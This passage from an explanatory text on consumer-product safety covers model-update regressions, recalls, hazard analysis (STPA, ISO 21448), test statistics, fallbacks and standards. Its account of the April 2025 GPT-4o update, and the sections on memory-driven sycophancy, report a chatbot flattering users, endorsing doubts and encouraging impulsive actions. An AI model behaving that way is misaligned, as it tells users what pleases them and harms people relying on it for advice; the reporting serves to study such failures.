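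The maker has to choose the limit from tests with real fires, because the owner's dismissals contain no information about them. The maker could also let the threshold drift back to 0.50 after a month, so that an old habit does not affect the alarm for years. A simple smoke sensor that sounds the alarm at a fixed smoke density, whatever the learned score, would protect against fires that the detector scores below even the original threshold.

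Some products already have bounds like these, such as Face ID's passcode check. Google's *Thermostat safety temperatures* describes a safety limit on the Nest thermostat that is separate from its learned schedule. If the house gets too cold, the heating comes on even when the owner has switched the thermostat off. This protection is on by default, but the equivalent protection against heat is off by default in homes with central air conditioning.

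For a language model, developers can add a penalty that grows as the new version's word probabilities move away from the old version's. Han and colleagues used such a penalty, and the chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often. The average change can be small even when a few kinds of conversation change a lot. Reducing the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 helped more visibly, since the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes at the lower weight, but it also eliminated about two thirds of the extra hearts.

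Limiting memory involves a similar trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories whose wording was similar enough to the user's question. At the strictest setting, the rate of sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories properly rose from 20 to 97 per cent. That filter would probably discard the memory of the nut allergy when a parent asked for a biscuit recipe.

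Improving the notes an assistant keeps has fewer drawbacks than keeping fewer notes. Bensal and colleagues had a memory system also record the assistant's side of the conversation, and separately tried storing a summary of the whole exchange. Both changes substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

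## Over-the-air updates that change behaviour

An over-the-air update changes every unit the maker can reach, often within a day or two, whereas a smoke alarm that learns from its owner's dismissals changes in only one house. Owners may not notice the update until the product behaves differently. Unlike the alarm's drifting threshold, an update is normally tested before release, but the protection this gives depends on what the tests cover.

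### From new data to installation

Suppose customers report that the camera-guided mower doesn't stop for children at dusk. The company collects 5,000 dusk images, pays people to label them, adds them to the old training data and retrains the model. Engineers compress the new model to fit the mower's chip and compare it with the old one on test images. If the new model does better, they combine it with the rest of the mower's software and add a digital signature, a code that lets a mower check that the package came from the company. Each mower downloads the package, installs it at its charging station and restarts.

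Any of these steps can introduce a fault. The labellers may overlook half-hidden children, or compression may push a score to the wrong side of the threshold. The new model may be more accurate but slower, so that the blade stops later. It may also do well on stored test images but poorly in use, because the same update changed the camera software and live images now arrive at irregular intervals. Checking the package's signature confirms its source but doesn't detect any of these faults.

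Offline mowers keep the old version, so two versions may be in use for months. But a chatbot's model runs on the company's servers, and customers get the new version with their next message after the company switches.

### How a better average hides new errors

Suppose engineers test the old and new models on the same 10,000 situations. The old model gets 500 wrong. The new one fixes 300 of those errors but makes 200 new ones.

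| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 |

Errors fall from 500 to 400, so accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent. But 200 of those 400 errors occur in situations that the mower handled correctly before the update. These regressions affect 2 per cent of all situations.

The accuracy figures don't show this because they depend only on the difference between the errors fixed and the errors introduced. A model would also reach 96 per cent if it fixed 100 errors and introduced none, or fixed all 500 and introduced 400. To count regressions, the engineers have to run both models on the same situations and compare their answers in each one. They also need to know which errors changed. If the 300 fixed errors were needless stops for shadows and the 200 new ones are failures to detect children, the update has made the mower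 more dangerous even though its accuracy has risen.

A new version of a model can make errors that the old version didn't, even if their training differed only by chance. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were right 78.3 per cent of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would make about 5 per cent of the images newly wrong without improving overall accuracy. Large improvements in accuracy don't prevent such regressions. When they replaced an early classifier with a far more accurate one, about 3 per cent of the images went from right to wrong.

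Language systems behave in much the same way. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found regressions across a range of text-classification tasks, even after very small changes to training. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates to small language models that anyone can download. The updates raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 points, but on one set of programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one updated model changed its answer from the blue whale, which the test counted as correct, to the howler monkey.

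*MUSCLE* (2024) reports that regressions were more common in updates that brought only a small gain. A maker therefore has least reason to replace a working safety function when the new model is only slightly better on average.

### Training a new model to keep old successes

Yan and colleagues tried to reduce regressions by giving extra weight, during retraining, to the examples the old model got right. Regressions fell only from 6.4 to 5.7 per cent on one image collection and rose from 7.8 to 11.1 per cent on another.

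A method they called focal distillation worked much better. It adds a second penalty to the usual one:

total penalty = error on the labelled examples + λ × distance from the old model's outputs

The distance counts for more on examples that the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. On the first collection, this method cut regressions from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent, while the new model's overall error rate stayed at about 30 per cent. Averaging the outputs of several models cut regressions to 1.7 per cent but needed about 16 times as many parameters, which would be hard to fit into a mower. The test was easier than most real updates because the new model had the same design and training data as the old one.

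Other methods start from a new model that already exists. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) deals with retraining after a company has collected more data, and blends the two sets of parameters:

blended parameter = (1 − α) × old parameter + α × new parameter

A small α keeps the product close to its old behaviour but may also lose some of the improvement. *MUSCLE* instead trains a small add-on for the new model. In one update that had left accuracy almost unchanged, the add-on cut regressions from about 10 to 6 per cent and also improved accuracy. In another, where accuracy had already risen by 8 points, the add-on slightly increased regressions.

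A company could also keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one seems most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10 per cent of requests. Those requests are hard to identify. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the two models' word probabilities helped more often with hard mathematics and programming. Only one of the three cases they examined most closely produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The method also needs access to the models' internal calculations, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't provide.

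All of these methods are designed to preserve the old model's correct answers. That is usually sensible, but if the old mower's model recognised children partly by their shadows, a new model trained to imitate it may rely on shadows too.

### Updates and users' expectations

People adapt to a product's weaknesses. A parent who has seen the mower fail at dusk may run it only at midday. If an update fixes that problem but makes the mower miss children on wet grass, the precaution no longer helps, and the parent has no reason to suspect wet grass.

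*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect with an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Always accepting the advice would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, so players could make money only by learning when the AI was wrong.

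Marvin's errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as "wrong on blue squares". Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players, Marvin was now wrong on only part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Those players did worse than people whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent, because they had to learn a new pattern.

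In an invented extreme case, a player who knows the old error pattern perfectly checks the 20 objects in every 100 that Marvin gets wrong and accepts its answers on the other 80, earning 80 × 4 = 320 cents. Suppose an update corrects all 20 old errors but adds 15 among the other 80 objects. If the player carries on as before, they accept 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earn 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. Their income falls by 94 per cent even though Marvin's accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent.

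The players learned the result of every decision, and their scores settled again after the disruption. A parent watching a mower gets far less feedback, because children seldom cross its path, and may misjudge its limits for years. However, Marvin's errors were easy to describe. If owners can see no pattern in a product's errors, they have little accurate knowledge that an update could make wrong.

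Bansal and colleagues also trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved the prediction of deaths in hospital, but the new version of one type of model was right in only 40 per cent of the cases that the old version had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors could, up to a point, preserve more of the old successes with little loss of overall performance.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

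OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, before it released one that it had to withdraw. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into a single model. In this update, the changes were meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. Training also included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

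Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's tendency to flatter. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

The new model then went through the company's usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
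| Safety tests, mainly for malicious use and high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the checks before release did not cover it. The expert testers did not name it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to choose between their impressions and the favourable results of the tests and the trial. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

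The trial was a poor check for this fault. It measured how people rated and used the model, and training had also rewarded good ratings, so a flattering answer could do well in both. The testers' doubts were vaguer, but they were based on a different kind of evidence.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had concentrated too much on short-term feedback.

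OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so people who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice had no warning that the advice might differ. The company acknowledged possible risks to mental health but gave no count of people harmed. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's judgement.

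### Tesla's false collision warnings

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners who were trying an early version of Full Self-Driving. By the next morning some were reporting collision warnings and emergency braking when there was nothing to avoid.

Tesla traced the fault to communication between two chips, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). One chip was in sleep mode while the parked car was in Sentry Mode, which monitors the surroundings, or was waiting for a command to drive itself to its owner. After the car woke, the connection could fail. The neural networks that interpret video then ran less consistently than they should have, and sometimes gave other vehicles a negative velocity. The braking software presumably treated those vehicles as coming towards the car.

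According to the filing, the cause was an ordinary communication fault rather than the networks' training. The fault disrupted the networks, and their wrong outputs led other software to brake. Testing the networks on stored video could have missed the problem. To catch it, an engineer would have had to put a whole car to sleep, wake it and drive it near other vehicles.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it, and on the others it switched off the warnings and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By Sunday evening engineers had reproduced the fault at will, found its cause and written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. The temporary remedy carried its own risk, because some owners had meanwhile driven without automatic emergency braking.

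Tesla decided on Tuesday to recall the cars. When it first reported the recall to NHTSA, on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars already had the correction. The final count was 11,728 cars, and all of them had the new software by 12 November. Tesla had received 39 reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries. Few cars were affected because the release had gone only to the early-access group, which in effect made it a staged release.

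### Hazards of updating without learning

Conventional software can fail in the same way. In 2025 Volvo sent some of its hybrid and electric cars an update to fix faulty reversing cameras. The update also changed the brake software, and NHTSA warned that affected cars could lose their brakes completely while driving downhill.

The fault appeared only when the driver was using a mode that slows the car when the accelerator is released, and had coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds without touching the brake. Pressing the brake pedal could then remove all braking. Volvo told NHTSA that it had released the software on 25 April, received the first report on 13 May and reproduced the fault on 11 June (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392*, 2025). By then 11,469 US cars were affected. Volvo knew of three accidents, none with injuries.

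Neither filing mentions a learned component. The hazard came from changing software that had worked, and from a repair to one part that affected another. Tesla discovered its fault overnight, while Volvo took weeks, probably because every parked Tesla in one of the two sleep modes had to wake up, whereas few drivers coast downhill for so long. An update that causes no complaints in its first week may still contain a fault that appears only under rarer conditions.

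Tesla and Volvo could each correct a specific fault, but OpenAI had no single faulty line of code to fix. It could restore the old model quickly because it had kept a copy, but to build a better one it had to change its training rewards and its tests.

A maker can also introduce a hazard deliberately, without any malfunction. In October 2020, Tesla gave early testers a feature that let the car roll slowly through some junctions where every driver must stop. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* says the car did this only under certain conditions. In January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, Tesla agreed to disable the feature, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. Throughout those 15 months, the car would have passed a test against Tesla's own specification.

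### When a supplier changes the model

When a supplier replaces the language model behind a talking toy such as Kumma, the toy's replies change even if the toy company has changed nothing. Suppliers often let customers stay on one version of a model, but they eventually retire it. The toy company then has to accept a newer model, find another supplier or switch the toy off.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured what happens when the instructions stay the same and the model changes. The models had to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answered a search query. The researchers counted how often each grade matched a person's, using two sets of instructions. One asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model work through a list of questions first. Some of the results on one collection of passages were:

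| Old model → new model | Matches, direct grading | Matches, list of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 56% → 36% | 39% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3-8B | 58% → 43% | 48% → 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 47% → 54% | 52% → 53% |

The same change of GPT model made one set of instructions work much worse and the other somewhat better. The Gemini update improved direct grading but still turned 5.7 per cent of correct grades into wrong ones. Random variation is unlikely to explain these changes, since repeated runs of another series of Gemini models gave almost identical scores.

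A toy's safety filter may work much like the grading of search results, with a language model scoring each reply for danger. A change in the model's strictness would be enough to disrupt the filter. If the toy blocks replies that score 2 or more, and the new model gives a 1 where the old one gave a 2, the toy will let those replies through. A change in strictness probably explains part of GPT-5 Mini's lost agreement with the human grades, because its direct grades still rose and fell with them almost as closely as before (the correlation went from 0.61 to 0.56).

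The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) described EU rules under which the company that puts a product on the market is responsible for all of it, including parts made by others. That gives the toy company a reason to watch for changes, but once the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the company can compare it with the new one only if it has saved the old model's answers to a set of test questions.

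### When updates and services end

A product can also become less safe because its maker stops updating it. A mower that no longer receives updates keeps using the last model it installed, even as the lawn and the family around it change. The company will not fix that model's known errors or any discovered later.

Closing the servers can have a more sudden effect. The European Commission gives the example of a connected fire alarm that loses its connection and so might not alert its user to a fire. An alarm with its own sensor and siren would still wake people in the house, but it could not message someone at work. This matters most if people rely on the message, for instance when they leave an elderly parent alone during the day. Owners can tell when a product stops working altogether without its servers, as Moxie's maker expected its robot to do. An alarm that still shows a green light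 after its messages have stopped is more dangerous because its owner may not notice the failure.

### The speed of repair

Refusing all updates would not be safe either. In the worked example, an owner who keeps the old model avoids 200 new errors but still has 300 that the update would have fixed.

Updates can also remove a hazard much faster than a conventional recall. Suppose the 11,728 Teslas with the braking fault each had it for a day and a half, for a total of about 18,000 car-days of exposure. If owners had needed to visit a garage, and had done so at an even rate over six months, the average car would have had the fault for 90 days and the total would have passed a million car-days. This comparison slightly favours updates, because it was also an update that delivered the fault to the cars in a single night.

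A manufacturer can sometimes reduce a danger before it has a full repair. In October 2025, an update caused some Jeep Wrangler hybrids to lose power while driving. Within a week of the first reports, the manufacturer changed a setting on its own systems to prevent this, while engineers still worked on the final remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). In 2017, according to the European Commission, a smartphone maker sent an update that cut a dangerous phone's battery capacity to zero, so that owners who had not returned the phone would stop using it.

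An over-the-air fix has no effect until the product installs it. By 15 July 2025, more than a month after Volvo's first safety notice, about 1,000 of the 11,469 affected cars still had the faulty brake software. NHTSA told their owners not to use the driving modes that could trigger the fault until they had installed the new version.

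## Finding and limiting hazards before sale

An over-the-air repair reaches customers only after they have been exposed to the hazard, so makers try to find hazards before a product ships. Engineers traditionally look for parts that can break. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the components, work out how each could fail and trace the consequences. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

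For the camera-guided mower, these methods would find a cracked lens, a loose connector and a worn blade brake. They could easily miss a case where the camera and model are both working but give a sitting child a score of 0.3.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, attribute the gap to an assumption that parts behave the same together as they do alone. In one of their examples, a rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices all worked as designed, but the motion of the local car ferries set them off, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

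The European safety standard for robot mowers has a similar emphasis. Under an amendment, SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), testers introduce electronic faults one at a time and check that safety functions such as the manual stop still work. These tests don't show whether a working detector recognises a child.

### ISO 21448: dangerous without a fault

In the car industry, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) covers hazards in vehicles whose electronics have no fault. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by faults.

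ISO 21448 attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification leaves something out or the technology cannot perform well enough. An insufficiency creates a hazard only when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

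The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, and one of its examples resembles the Ford BlueCruise crashes. In that example, a car steers wrongly while its driver is inattentive, and the camera meant to detect inattention fails to do so. Harm occurs only if the steering and the camera both perform inadequately at once, so an engineer who examined each system separately could judge both acceptable.

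The standard sorts situations by whether the maker knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Applied to the mower, the four groups might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A child stands in plain view at noon, and tests show that the mower stops | A child sits on the lawn at dusk, and tests show that the mower often keeps going |
| **Unknown** | A child wears a dinosaur costume; nobody has tested this, but the mower would stop | A child sits behind the spray of a sprinkler; nobody has tested this, and the mower would keep going |

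*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how investigation uncovers unknown situations and redesign then makes them safe. The sprinkler is the hardest case because the maker has no reason to look for it.

Counting the situations in each group does not measure risk. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the frequency and severity of situations matter too. For example, a maker could lower the count by removing 50 situations in which the mower knocks over a flowerpot, but leave the one in which it cuts a child.

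The maker also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk but does not give figures for an acceptable level. A carmaker can start from traffic accident statistics, but a mower company has much less data to use. ISO 21448 also does not apply to mowers, because it covers only road vehicles.

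### From hazard to requirement: a mower example

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to search for hazards that involve no broken part. It treats an accident as a failure of control and includes people as well as machines. The example below applies its steps to the mower, with invented figures.

The loss is an injury to a person. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, the hazard is that the blade is turning while part of someone's body is within reach. A camera failure would be a cause, not a hazard. The first safety constraint is the reverse of the hazard, so the blade must not turn while anyone is within reach of it.

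**Drawing the control structure.** The mower's controller sends commands to the blade and wheels, and receives information from the camera, bump sensor and lift sensor. It acts on an estimate, such as "the lawn ahead is empty", that may be wrong. The owner controls the mower through buttons and an app, and the company controls it through the model and its threshold.

**List the unsafe commands.** A command can be unsafe in four ways:

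| | Stop the blade | Restart the blade |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A child crawls within reach and the blade keeps turning | No hazard |
| Given | No direct hazard | The owner is clearing grass from under the mower |
| Given at the wrong time | The command comes after the child has reached the blade | The blade starts before the warning signal has finished |
| Lasts too long or ends too soon | The stop ends while the child is still there | Does not apply to a single command |

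The same exercise covers the owner's commands. A parent at work might start the mower from a phone without knowing the children are in the garden.

**Finding the causes.** The controller might fail to stop the blade in time even if no part is broken. The model might give a low score at dusk, the child might approach from behind, or the software might wait for three images in a row. A correct command may also come too late because the blade takes two seconds to stop.

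**Write the requirements.** The mower has to recognise a child from at least this far away:

distance = closing speed × (detection delay + blade stopping time)

For a child who sits still, the required detection distance is the earlier 0.5 × (0.3 + 2), or about 1.2 metres. If a toddler runs towards the mower at 1.5 metres per second, the closing speed is 2 metres per second and the distance grows to 4.6 metres, which may be too far for a cheap camera. A brake that stops the blade in half a second reduces this distance to 1.6 metres.

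The most useful requirement may therefore be a better brake, which an engineer who only tried to improve the model would not have found. The full list might include:

- The blade stops within half a second of the command.
- The detector recognises standing, sitting and crawling children at 1.6 metres, with a miss rate below 0.5 per cent in stated light conditions.
- The mower returns to its charging station when the light falls below the tested level.
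- A guard keeps a child's foot or hand away from the blade even if the detector fails.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so reports from independent users would be more convincing, but these are limited. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023) notes that real-world examples and practical guidance are still hard to find.

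STPA is also harder to apply to learned components. *RL-STPA* (2026) observes that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered parts but need reinterpretation when the controller is a trained network. An analyst can write "the model misses a child at dusk" without knowing which children it misses or how often. STPA deliberately considers the worst case and ignores probability, so the maker needs tests to find out how often the model fails.

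### What failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a product fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This rule gives the 300 acceptable answers needed to show that a talking toy fails less than 1 per cent of the time. It also applies to hours of operation, so the company needs about three million hours without a failure to show that a mower fails less than once per million hours.

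A single mower would have to run nonstop for 342 years to complete about 3 million hours of testing. A fleet of 1,000 mowers, each running eight hours a day, would need 375 days. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

A product that only just meets the target, with a true rate of one failure per million hours, has only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, which requires three million hours without a failure. A product ten times safer still has a 26 per cent chance of failing it. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a product misses the target.

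#### Assumptions that fail in practice

The rule applies only if the hours are independent. If the company runs its 1,000 mowers on 50 lawns and failures depend mainly on the lawn, the test is closer to 50 trials than to three million. By the same rule, up to 6 per cent of customers' lawns could then have a feature that regularly makes the detector fail.

Tests also have to match the conditions of use. Three million hours on lawns without children provide no evidence of how often the product fails to detect a child, and testing in July provides little evidence of how it handles frost. Engineers' calculations can also be wrong. Leveson and Thomas recount that a manufacturer expected the cells of an aircraft battery to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

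Test hours are good evidence of safety only if somebody notices every failure. If a robot mower passes ten centimetres from a crawling child without reacting, and nobody is watching, the hour is logged as uneventful. The product also has to stay the same, because each update to the model makes the earlier hours weaker evidence about the new version.

#### Targeted tests and simulation

Staged tests can save a lot of time. Suppose a child crosses the mower's path once in every 1,000 hours of use, and a detector failure can cause an injury only then. The target of one failure per million hours becomes one failure per 1,000 crossings, and 3,000 staged crossings without a failure would be enough.

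That saving depends on knowing how often children cross. If they actually cross once in 100 hours, the same 3,000 trials support only a weaker claim of one failure per 100,000 hours. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that sufficiently representative figures for cars have to come from customers' own vehicles, and they are developing a way to summarise those drives. There is no obvious equivalent source of data for lawns, and parents may not want a mower to record their children.

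Staged tests also need repetition. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, a mower once turned away from a dead hedgehog without touching it. The researchers could not reproduce the result and suspected that the mower had detected something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test.

The choice of test object also affects what a test can show. The European mower standard allows a maker to rely on a non-contact sensor to slow the mower before impact if the sensor responds to an upright cylinder 7 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres high. The cylinder matches its background in colour and the surrounding air in temperature, so it is hard to detect by colour or heat. But a model trained to recognise people might correctly rate the cylinder as unlikely to be a person, and a distance sensor that detects it easily could miss a hand lying flat on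 the grass.

Simulation can cover far more combinations of conditions than a test team could stage. A team might render 100,000 scenes with different light, clothing and postures, and find that most misses involve green clothes in low light. It can then test that combination with physical dummies. Failures in simulation help the team choose what to test, but successes are weaker evidence because the simulation may leave out conditions such as a wet lens or glare from a low sun.

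Both approaches work best for situations that someone thought to include. ISO 21448 also requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous situations is acceptable, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. Long trials in ordinary gardens are still needed to gather that evidence, although they cannot prove very low failure rates.

### Safety fallbacks

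A safety fallback is a simpler mechanism that limits or overrides the learned component when it may be wrong. A good fallback may reduce how much proof of reliability the learned component needs, provided the two don't tend to fail in the same situations.

#### Force and speed limits

Under the European standard, a robot mower may deliver at most 5 joules of kinetic energy to an obstacle. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 10-kilogram mower can travel at up to 1 metre per second and a 20-kilogram one at about 0.7. For the first half-second after impact, the mower may push with no more than 260 newtons, roughly the weight of 26 kilograms. After that, the limit is 130 newtons.

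These limits work whether or not the software recognises a child, but they apply to the collision, not the blade. When the bump sensor detects an obstacle, the standard requires the wheels to stop before the blade can reach it, and the mower then to move away. The blade has to stop only if the sensor is still active after three seconds. This sequence doesn't protect a low, soft object that doesn't trip the sensor.

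Physical guards cover part of that gap. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), the international version of the mower standard, includes test probes shaped like the feet of a standing and a kneeling child.

#### Independent sensors

A second sensor helps most if it fails in different conditions from the camera. A heat sensor works in the dark, but both sensors may fail on a hot afternoon, when the lawn can be as warm as a child's skin and low sun can dazzle the camera.

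If either sensor can stop the blade, their false alarms add up. If the camera stops the mower needlessly in 1 per cent of cases and the heat sensor in 3 per cent, the pair does so in about 4 per cent. An owner tired of the interruptions may tape over a sensor.

Experts disagree about thresholds even for simple sensors. The British committee voted against the 2015 European mower standard, and BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015) records the committee's concern about the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates.

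#### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can compare each image with the training data and flag those that look too different. One common method compares the values the network computes internally for the new image with those it computed for training images. On a robotic mower, the first snow of winter might trigger the monitor and send the mower back to its charging station.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can raise false alarms and miss some of the detector's errors. It may stop the mower for a new garden gnome that the detector would have handled correctly. More seriously, it may not flag a child half hidden by a shrub on an ordinary green lawn, so the detector misses the child without any warning. The monitor therefore needs separate tests on cases the detector is known to miss.

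#### Safe shutdown

Stopping is a good fallback for a mower. If the mower loses a signal it needs for recognising its working area, the European standard requires it to stop the blade within five seconds and travel no more than 1 metre. To restart it after a manual stop, a person has to either take two separate actions, enter a code or answer prompts, so a stray tap on a button is not enough.

Shutdown fails if the product doesn't detect that it needs to stop, or if stopping is itself dangerous. For example, a car that halts in the fast lane may cause a crash. ISO 21448 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot finish a trip, since there may be no completely safe state. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it outside its design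 conditions.

Shutting down is also unsafe for some household products. A smoke alarm that shuts down when its model's confidence is low leaves the family unprotected. A robot helping an elderly person out of a chair would let them fall if it cut its power halfway, and might trap them if it froze. Such products need a fallback mode that keeps working with reduced functions. The alarm could use a fixed smoke threshold, and the robot could lower the person slowly, with enough stored energy to do so in a power cut. Engineers have to test fallback modes as carefully as the main one, because they get little experience from use of a mode that runs once in five years.

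### Design standards and the products they leave out

**UL 3300** covers consumer and service robots. The 2024 edition, published in April 2025, adds requirements for robotic functions to those for the rest of the product (UL, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots*, 2025). When UL (2020) issued the first version, it said the evaluation focused on movement, fire and electric shock, outside manipulation, types of user and surroundings.

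UL 3300 has large exclusions: it does not apply to robot vacuums, toys intended only for children, or robots that steady or move people at home. Robot vacuums and toys have their own standards. Robot mowers are probably excluded too, because their own standard covers their robotic functions. ULSE's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) gives restaurants, grocery shops and banks as typical settings.

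**UL 4600**, "Evaluation of Autonomous Products" (third edition, 2023), requires a maker to present a structured argument, with evidence, that its product is acceptably safe, but it sets no maximum failure rate. CPSC staff listed it in 2021 among the standards they could build on. Despite its broad title, it concentrates on vehicles that drive without human supervision, which leaves out household appliances and partially automated cars such as those with Autopilot.

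ISO published the first edition of **ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It extends the car industry's existing standards to matters such as training data and the evidence for a model's safety. It does not cover household products.

The work with the widest potential reach is a technical report from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes how to use AI within a safety function and how to use conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. As a technical report, it does not set requirements.

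The first part of its planned successor, TS 22440, will set requirements to be used alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

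Even after publication, TS 22440 may not apply to the mower. IEC's family of appliance standards takes precedence over general standards on the same subject, so the appliance committees would probably have to write the new requirements into their own documents. IEC also recommends that countries wait at least 36 months before adopting a new edition, and a mower company could replace its model many times in that period. In the meantime, a general provision helps because a machine that meets every written requirement can still fail to comply if an examiner finds that some other feature reduces its safety.

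### Safety arguments and the paperwork objection

A safety argument, or safety case, connects a claim about a product to the evidence for it. The mower company might claim that its mower is acceptably safe around children in daylight. It would support this claim with narrower ones about the detector, the brake and the guard, each backed by test results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a machine learning component that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking.

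Critics object that a safety case can become mere paperwork. The people writing it know the conclusion before they begin, and their employer wants to sell the product, so they may gather only favourable evidence. A long safety case can also discourage people from checking it. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people who produced it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

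Defenders reply that a written argument gives outsiders something specific to challenge. Suppose the mower company claims a miss rate below 0.5 per cent and cites 600 trials without a miss. The arithmetic is right, since 3 / 600 is 0.5 per cent. But a reviewer who sees that all 600 trials took place on four lawns can reject the claim. If the company had reported only that its mower "passed extensive testing", outsiders could not have found this weakness.

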